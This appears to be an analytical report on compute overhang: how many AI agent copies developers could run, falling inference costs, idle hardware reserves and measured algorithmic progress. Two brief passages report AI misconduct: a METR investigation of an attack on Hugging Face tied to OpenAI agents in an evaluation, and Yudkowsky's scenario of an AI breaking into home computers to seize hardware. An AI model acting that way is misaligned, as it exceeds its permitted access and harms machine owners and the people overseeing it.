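The newest estimate, from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole world's supply. It starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, because shortages of it limit chip production. It projects shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027, converts them into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on today's most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours a week as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The estimate depends heavily on the model. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than ten times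 the upper figure for the most capable models.

No single developer will have all that hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. A company that had a tenth of the hardware and used half of its share for agents could run roughly 2 million to 9 million of them. That is similar to Epoch's estimate from a year earlier. It therefore seems fair to say that one leading company could run millions of agents with a model like today's, though I would not rely much on a more exact figure.

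The known groups of agents that laboratories have run together are much smaller. In its August 2026 investigation of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, METR counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents in the evaluation behind the attack. This was one experiment and provides little evidence about OpenAI's total number of agents, but it suggests that getting agents to work together is a separate problem from having the chips to run them.

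### When a task takes a hundred times as many tokens

In these estimates, a model's running cost depends only on its size. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that developers were changing this relationship by scaling up inference. A reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps, can use thousands of tokens on a question that an older chatbot answered in a few dozen. If a developer reaches a new level of ability this way, its first system at that level will be expensive to run, and the developer may be able to afford only a few copies.

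If the model in the worked example needed 100 times as many tokens for each task, the chips could still run 390,000 copies at 10 tokens per second, but each copy would take 100 times as long to finish a task. Together, they would complete tasks only as fast as 3,900 of the original copies. To finish each task in the original time, a developer would have to run 3,900 copies at 1,000 tokens per second, if its hardware could go that fast.

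A factor of 100 is plausible. Lee's *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check* describes an experiment at KAIST, a South Korean university, with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. An agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times as much energy on the chips as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at the same time took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82 per cent, so part of the extra energy use came from an inefficient method. Lee also cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold.

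Behind Ord's argument is a trade between training and inference that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson analysed in 2023. A developer can often reach the same performance in more than one way. It can train a smaller model and let it make several attempts at each problem, or it can spend more on training so that one short attempt is enough. What matters for the overhang is a ratio:

tasks the training compute could pay for = training compute / inference compute per task

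If a developer makes the training run ten times smaller and compensates with ten times as much inference per task, this ratio falls a hundredfold, and the reverse trade raises it a hundredfold. In practice, the amount of inference needed to replace a given amount of training varies by method, and extra attempts at a task stop helping once nobody can tell which attempt is right.

Developers have commercial reasons both to make inference cheap and to spend heavily on it. A company with hundreds of millions of users saves money by spending more on training to make each answer cheaper, which also increases the number of copies it could run. But a company that wants to be first to show a new ability can reach it months earlier by spending more on inference. The first demonstration of an ability is therefore likely to come when few copies can run, and a cheaper version will follow.

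### Prices per token and prices per task

How soon the cheap version follows depends on how fast running costs fall. The most quoted figures are prices per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports, from Stanford's AI Index, that a model with GPT-3.5's performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024. These figures don't contradict Ord's point, because a user pays for all the tokens in an answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but each task takes ten times as many, the task costs the same.

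The cost of completing a fixed set of problems to a fixed standard is better evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) assembled what it describes as the largest collection of prices for running benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks depended on using more costly models.

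Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI gave Ord a similar answer. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog's account of the exchange, Denain agreed that reinforcement learning leads to heavier use of inference but thought Ord had underestimated how quickly inference costs fall. At the upper end of his range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 the year after.

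*The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found an even faster decline. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This cost reflects both the number of tokens each model used and the price of each token. Pplware's Portuguese summary of the report, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score at an average of $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004.

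If costs fall 13-fold a year, a system that starts out 100 times too expensive reaches the original cost in a little under two years. If they fall fivefold a year, it takes nearly three. So if Ord is right, the arrival of many copies is delayed but not prevented. The delay matters a good deal to whether progress is sudden. An increase from thousands of copies to hundreds of thousands over two years would be very fast by most standards, but people would see it coming.

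Benchmark prices could mislead in either direction. Developers may train their models for the tests, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from doing a week of engineering work, so the cost of useful tasks may be falling more slowly. Part of the decline also comes from better chips, which aren't yet available to a developer when a new system appears. On the other hand, prices include profit. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a new level, by 66 per cent a quarter, and slowed to 32 per cent after two years. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports one of their explanations, that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, the new system cost its developer less to run than the price suggested, and the developer could have run more copies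 from the start.

### Memory and competing demand

The formula of 2N FLOP per token also leaves out some of the work. A language model compares each new token with the earlier ones in its context, the text it has in front of it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a fuller version:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N + 2 × layers × context length × width

"Layers" is the number of processing stages in the network, and "width" is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For the design in that paper, the second term is smaller than the first when the context is shorter than twelve times the width. With a width of 10,000 and a context of 2,000 tokens, the second term adds less than 2 per cent. With a context of 262,000 tokens, it is more than twice as large as the first. Many newer models make these comparisons with less computation, but long contexts still add some,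 and agents that work for hours build up very long contexts.

Memory can limit the number of copies before computing power does. Copies on the same machine share one set of parameters, but each copy needs its own store of intermediate results for the text in its context. The chip has to fetch that store, along with the parameters, for every new token. Lee notes that when a model writes one token at a time, memory speed can limit it more than calculation speed. Agents mostly reread text they have already seen. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from stored prompts. Those tokens take little new calculation but still occupy memory.

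For this reason, a chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* rates chips on how well they serve agents. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip, on Li's model workload. When Epoch checked this against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

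The worked example assumed that chips do as much useful arithmetic when they run a model as when they train it. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch assumed that inference used only 5 to 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed. If training used 40 per cent and inference uses 10, the number of copies falls from 390,000 to about 97,000.

A developer also needs its chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model, which takes a large cluster of its own. In AI 2027, the leading company gives 35 per cent of its compute to experiments and 20 per cent to producing artificial training data, which is partly why its million copies get only 6 per cent. A new model can take over the chips that serve its predecessor, but then most of its copies will be answering the same customers' questions a little better than before. The company would have to turn paying customers away to set all the copies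 to work on something else.

Companies would give up much less revenue by moving chips to a new model if they had built more capacity than their customers wanted. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers' annual revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. But using just a fifth of the projected hardware to serve paying users at current prices would require revenue of between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. They raise the possibility of a glut of agents. In a glut, many suitable chips would be underused, and companies could immediately use them to run a much better model.

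### What one more copy is worth

Even if the chips are available, a million copies may not achieve a million times as much as one. They come closest on work that divides into separate jobs, such as answering letters or checking invoices. But if a tenth of the work on a single hard problem has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster than one copy could. Shulman and Sandberg attributed slow progress in AI research to such sequential steps, and Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that they could hold back even millions of automated researchers, who would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

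Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, a thousand copies would almost certainly produce at least one solution, though somebody would still have to recognise it. But if they all lack an idea the solution requires, a million copies may do no better than one. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that larger groups solve many problems faster, but that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that the data are thin and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

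A developer can get around some of these limits by running fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person can work through an argument in a fiftieth of the time, even if the argument can't be split up. Amodei points out that such a system might still have to wait for the physical world, or for other software, to respond. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a chemical reaction, for example. Speed therefore helps most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result at once.

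## Hardware built for other purposes or standing idle

The copies counted so far run on chips the developer already controls, but most of the world's hardware belongs to somebody else. A developer that wanted to grow suddenly could take over chips bought for other work, get factories to switch from other products to AI chips, or spend more money. The speed of each option matters as much as the amount of hardware gained. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

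### Graphics chips in people's homes

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026). Most of these chips rendered video games, which requires doing the same simple calculations for millions of points on a screen at once. Chips built for that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

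If the average chip ran at 10^13 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of a mid-range gaming card at the time, a year's output of chips would have totaled 10^21 FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2021 totaled about 3.3 × 10^20, so gamers would have been buying about three times that much computing power every year.

Hardly any of this hardware could have helped to train a large model, partly because each card has so little memory. A parameter usually takes two bytes, so storing a model with 100 billion parameters requires 200 gigabytes. A card with 12 gigabytes could hold 6 per cent of the model. Training requires several times more memory than storing the parameters.

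The connections between the cards are an even bigger obstacle. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips in a training run work in parallel within each step, but each must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, sending 200 gigabytes takes nearly four and a half hours. In a run of 100,000 steps, the uploads alone would take about 50 years. Engineers can greatly reduce the delay by compressing the results and sharing them less often, but a data centre with fast cables avoids most of it.

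Gaming cards are a better reserve for running many copies of a small model than for training a large one. Running a small model is much easier because it may fit on one card, which then doesn't need to exchange data with other cards. Even so, a developer would need the consent of millions of owners, unless its AI broke into the machines, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

### AlexNet

Gaming hardware contributed to one famous jump in AI. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. They trained AlexNet, which had about 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million pictures in five or six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. The network was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory,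 so they put half of it on each.

AlexNet's five guesses for each picture missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. The record had therefore improved by 2.4 percentage points in a year, and AlexNet improved it by another 10.5, or about 4.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since this took one year, AlexNet came about 3.4 years early by AI Impacts' formula for the size of a jump, which fits AI Impacts' conclusion.

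It's harder to say which ingredient had been missing. Researchers had known how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation since 1986, and had used convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, since 1989. Nvidia released tools for running ordinary programs on its graphics cards in 2007. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the GTX 580 went on sale at the end of 2010. AlexNet also used some newer techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorised details.

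When AlexNet was trained, its main algorithm had been available for more than twenty years and its graphics cards for less than two. AlexNet therefore looks more like an algorithm overhang ended by cheap hardware and labelled pictures than a hardware overhang ended by a new algorithm. The cards' speed alone doesn't explain the timing, because cards half as fast would have finished training in about eleven days, and someone also had to think the experiment was worth trying.

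Price may have limited who could attempt work like AlexNet. A commenter on Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a LessWrong post, cites AlexNet in support of a forecast by Moravec. Moravec assumed that nobody would give AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had proved itself, so the field would have to wait until a graduate student could afford enough computing power for about $1,000. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, which together cost roughly that much.

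AlexNet used only two graphics cards, while gamers had bought many millions, so the size of that stock played no part in AlexNet's jump in performance. It mattered afterwards, when other laboratories could buy cards in shops to repeat and extend the work.

### Money that nobody had spent

Andy Jones wrote his post shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and it was mainly about unspent money. He put GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million, with perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, a combined total he rounded to $100 billion. That is 20,000 times GPT-3's training cost. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion, and Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from being profitable.

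Jones thought that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times its size at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with "timelines measured in months". Besides money, he considered whether there would be enough chips. Those used for GPT-3 amounted to about 1 per cent of the quarterly sales of Nvidia's data-centre business, so one project 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's sales, and several would use up the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips might also be a very different problem from connecting 500.

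No company announced anything close to a hundredfold increase in the following nine months. Jones then conceded that far less had happened than he had feared. He still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the money.

The comments under Jones's post suggest why. One reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, hadn't already trained such a model in private. Another replied that Google's laboratories didn't believe scale would be enough. In his view, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a guide. OpenAI couldn't match DeepMind's staff or funding, so it bet on simple methods and more compute. Yudkowsky had imagined a promising but weaker AI failing to convince a company's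 board, and this was a real example. The money was available and the method was public, but most people who could have paid for a larger model weren't yet convinced it would work.

Each successful model then provided some of the missing evidence. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years instead of a few months. Jones's figures imply that GPT-3 took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Grok 4, about five years later, took roughly a thousand times as much. Developers used much of the reserve Jones had identified, but in stages.

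Epoch AI gives two reasons why spending tends to grow this way. Investors don't know how well a much larger system will pay, so they prefer to increase the scale perhaps tenfold, see what it earns, and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers could hardly believe it. Larger projects also take longer to complete, as Epoch's estimates show:

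| Spending on compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About six months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Get new equipment into an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
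| About $300 billion | Get a new advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

A determined company can beat these times, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. But Epoch expects every tenfold increase in scale to add about a year on average, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, though the longest delays apply to projects larger than that.

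### From plenty to shortage

Newman describes the years since 2022 as a move from abundance to shortage. When ChatGPT appeared, the chip industry was already enormous and used to surges in demand, and its factories could easily switch between designs. There was plenty of digital text to train on, and most office work already happened on computers. He compares this with the early World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

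Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, as evidence of how much untapped potential there was. This figure is much too high. He also gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies growth of about 170-fold by May 2026, when he published the essay. A thousandfold increase at that pace would take almost six years.

Epoch's data suggest even less growth. The 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second of Nvidia hardware at the end of 2021 equals about 330,000 H100s. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, or about 60 times as many. Adding Google's own chips to the 2021 figure would make the increase smaller still. The thousandfold figure may come from a running total based on Epoch AI's sales database, which begins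 in 2022, so the total leaves out all earlier chips and starts near zero.

Even a 60-fold increase in four years is very large, and part of it came from factories switching products. The clearest evidence is from 2023, when the quarterly total for Nvidia's and Google's AI chips rose from about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter to 534,000 in the fourth, according to the same database. The chip industry can thus raise its output of AI hardware more than fourfold in nine months, which is very fast for heavy industry but slow compared with copying a program.

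Factories can repeat this only while much of their output still goes to other uses. An industry that gives 1 per cent of its output to AI could in principle raise that share a hundredfold, but one that already gives half can only double it. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026, and 69 per cent in 2027. Moving the rest to AI would increase AI's supply of DRAM by only 45 per cent, and nobody could buy a new phone or laptop. The shortage has already made phones and laptops more expensive.

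Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. *The Growing Compute Shortage* (June 2026), a note to clients from the investment firm Apollo, described memory prices as surging and capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as "effectively sold out". Re-equipping an existing factory takes about two years, mainly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

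Power is another constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the demand from that many chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so a developer that suddenly obtained ten million more chips might not have enough power to run them.

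### How much was left in 2026

Rising rents suggest that little suitable hardware is standing idle, since a large idle supply should be cheap to rent. Newman notes that the price of renting an H100, a four-year-old design, fell for years and then began to soar. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading laboratories were worried they had spent too little on compute, only months after talk of a bubble. The glut that Li and Bye considered possible for 2027 had not arrived by mid-2026.

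Some chips are idle only because nobody has installed them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that between 12 million and 16 million were running. The rest were in transit or waiting to be connected, so a sudden advance in software would not have made them available much sooner.

A larger reserve consists of working chips that the leading AI laboratories don't use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five laboratories had in December 2025:

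| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million chips, or 38 to 51 per cent of those then running. The rest are used to choose posts and advertisements for social media, generate pictures and video, run other companies' language models, or serve the cloud companies' outside customers.

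Other companies can get access to these chips quickly at the right price. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first data centre, Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. Newman attributes the deal to xAI having no good use for Colossus 1. That site alone would have increased Anthropic's end-of-2025 compute by a quarter.

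If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip running in the world at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown to seven to nine times what it was, which is a rough upper limit on what this reserve could add. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, so the takeover would have moved it forward by only about a year and a half. In 2020, by contrast, Jones described a reserve of money 20,000 times the cost of the leading model.

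The amount of money that could still be moved into AI hardware has shrunk too. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is nearly 1 per cent of the world's economic output, so another hundredfold increase would require roughly all of it. AI spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

A laboratory can also expand its research compute by reassigning chips that serve customers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers, it could have doubled its research compute overnight, an increase that takes six months at its usual growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, so using everything for research would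 have raised its research compute by about two thirds.

The largest possible increase is in the compute used for a single training run. Epoch AI examined spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a small share of research compute at all three. Most research compute goes to experiments. If a final run uses a tenth of a company's research compute, and research uses half of all its compute, then giving every chip to the next run could make that run 20 times as large. Training compute normally takes almost two years to grow that much.

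This is probably the most important remaining hardware reserve, because the company already has the chips and needs nobody else's permission to use them. It could not use all of them, though, because a training run needs chips with fast links between them. The largest known data centre in one of Epoch AI's summaries had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, well under half of OpenAI's total. Some of the compute that runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also belongs to cloud partners such as Microsoft and Amazon, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to move it to research.

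Turning customers away would also cut off the income that pays for the chips. Anthropic's $2.7 billion of compute for customers brought in $4.5 billion in revenue. A company would give up such revenue for a few months only if it expected the new model to be worth much more, for example because an experiment had just revealed a far better training method. In that case, the chips serving customers would be a real overhang, and outsiders might first notice a sudden shortage of service.

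### If brain scanning came last

All these reserves are modest because developers already have good uses for AI chips. Whole brain emulation is a useful thought experiment about a technology that nobody can use until one last piece arrives. It would involve scanning a human brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect, then running a working model of it on a computer. This would require a good enough scanner, an accurate account of how brain cells behave, and enough hardware. Sandberg hoped that emulation would allow a smoother transition, but he assumed that hardware would be the last piece to arrive. If scanning came last instead, the hardware might have been ready for years, and the first successful scan could lead to thousands of emulated people.

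Nobody knows how much computing power an emulation would take. If it takes 10^18 FLOP per second, each emulation would need 1,000 H100s, which deliver about 10^15 each. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could then support 16,000 emulations. If each emulation needed 10^21 FLOP per second, the same hardware could support only 16.

Memory might be a tighter limit than arithmetic. The human brain has roughly 10^14 connections between its cells. At four bytes per connection, one emulation would take up 400 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 5,000 H100s. Unlike copies of a language model, emulated people would learn different things, so each would need a separate set of connections. The number of emulations the hardware could run would therefore fall from 16,000 to 3,200. If the supply of hardware then doubled every year for a decade while engineers worked on the scanner,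 it could run more than 3 million.

Scientists would presumably emulate worms, flies and mice first, so people would have some warning. But Christiano's argument, that a slightly worse version of a technology comes earlier and already makes money, is weaker here. An emulated mouse couldn't do an accountant's job even badly, and a human emulation with a tenth of its connections missing might not work at all. Companies would therefore have little reason to buy hardware for emulations before human emulation works, and a threshold like this leaves a resource unused until someone crosses it.

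The hardware would also have to be cheap. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, which is at most about $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, an emulation running on 5,000 of them could cost up to $250 million a year. The emulation would have to become about 1,000 times cheaper to compete with an employee who costs $250,000 a year. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take about 26 years. If the scanner arrived before then, the first emulated people would be rare and expensive, even if AI chips were plentiful. If it arrived much later, businesses could afford to run emulations in large numbers as soon as the first one worked.

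## How much better algorithms get out of the same hardware

A developer that cannot get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has if somebody finds a better method. Nobody can say in advance how much more, because the methods do not exist yet. The gain is easier to measure in hindsight, by running a modern program on an old machine to see how much sooner people could have had the same result.

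### Chess on old machines

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper gave a well-known example from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 while performing about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later, the program Deep Junior drew a match with him at about 15 billion per second, a hundredth as many. If the two programs were equally strong, the computing power needed to play at that level had halved about every 11 months. The comparison is rough because each match lasted only six games and Deep Blue did much of its work on 480 purpose-built chess chips, whose operations are hard to convert into ordinary instructions.

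In the LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran a more careful test with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. These programs look ahead through possible moves, so on a slower computer they examine fewer positions in the time allowed. Hippke imitated old machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of Stockfish and against older programs, then used old speed tests to match each limit to a processor and a year.

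On 2019 hardware, Stockfish had an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on results against other players) of about 3,400. At 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. An Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 could manage 70 million, so with the right program, an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

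Three years understates the gap because Deep Blue was much bigger than a desktop computer. Compared with the best PC programs of each period, Stockfish 8 was at most slightly more than ten years ahead, which Hippke equates to a 100-fold to 1,000-fold saving in computing power. The dates could be wrong by up to two years, which hardly matters for a gap this large. Giving the program the same amount of memory throughout is more doubtful, because very old computers would not have had that much.

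The advantage also shrank on the even older 386 machines, which are too slow to do much with any program. Neural networks suit old processors even less. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around one, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points, and some of its networks may be too large to run on old machines.

Programmers discovered the improvements behind the ten-year gap one at a time, which fits the smooth rise in ratings that AI Impacts found.

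Whether anyone in 1994 could have used this reserve is also debatable. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes in thousands of games on volunteers' computers and keep the changes that win. Leela's network learned from millions of games against itself on modern graphics chips. Programmers who had only 486s would have struggled to produce Stockfish 8, even though a 486 could have run it.

Christiano raised a related doubt in 2021, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He proposed comparing Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a recent version of Stockfish on both old and new hardware. If Stockfish's lead is much larger on new hardware, then its programmers mainly found ways to use bigger computers, and their work would have helped less on 1995 machines.

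### Planning and logic problems

The production-planning benchmark, with its 43,000-fold gain from algorithms and 1,000-fold gain from hardware, looks much more impressive than chess. The US President's council took it from Martin Grötschel, a German optimisation researcher. By his account, one planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. The 82-year figure must be an estimate, since nobody ran a computer for that long. The benchmark also covers only one problem. Better algorithms often help most on the largest problems, so a large enough example can make almost any old method look hopeless.

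*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several broader comparisons. Bixby found that CPLEX, a commercial program for this kind of planning, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, with slower progress after that. Koch and colleagues compared programs from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found that better algorithms gave a ninefold gain on ordinary planning problems, or one doubling about every six years, and a 50-fold gain on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Faster machines contributed another factor of 20 to both.

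Fichte, Hecher and Szeider came closest to the test Christiano wanted. They got decades-old computers working again and used them to run SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers on hardware from 2019. Better software alone would therefore have improved the 1999 machines' results about as much as twenty years of hardware progress did.

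These fields may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had hardly improved. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware.

### How researchers measure progress in language models

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic efficiency in neural networks is to measure how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. Matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed halved every 16 months. The estimated gain depends heavily on the level chosen, because older methods need only a little more compute to reach an easy level but might need an almost unlimited amount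 to reach a very hard one.

Ho and his co-authors tried to avoid depending on one level by fitting a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, which relates a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters except N and D are constants estimated from the data. The researchers then treated better methods as if they made the model bigger and the text longer, by a fixed percentage each year. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because the growth rates add:

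1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8

Their best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a nearly threefold fall each year, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the researchers did not observe a gain that large between any two models in their data.

A second team led by Ho used benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and assumed that:

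capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because each generation came in several sizes made with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

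Small differences in k change the yearly factor a great deal. It is 4 with the value of k from Llama 2 and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each score on a combined index of benchmarks, the post fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the typical line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

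| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models up to 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025 | Score on a benchmark index | 16-fold to 60-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI's also includes later training that makes the model more capable. MIRI's estimate also measures catching up, which is easier than being first because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can use distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives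 the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took only 3 per cent of the compute to train.

Distillation requires a large, expensive model to exist first, so it could not have made the older hardware more useful before then. Rapid catch-up is therefore good evidence that abilities will spread, but poor evidence that the leading developer is about to make a sudden advance.

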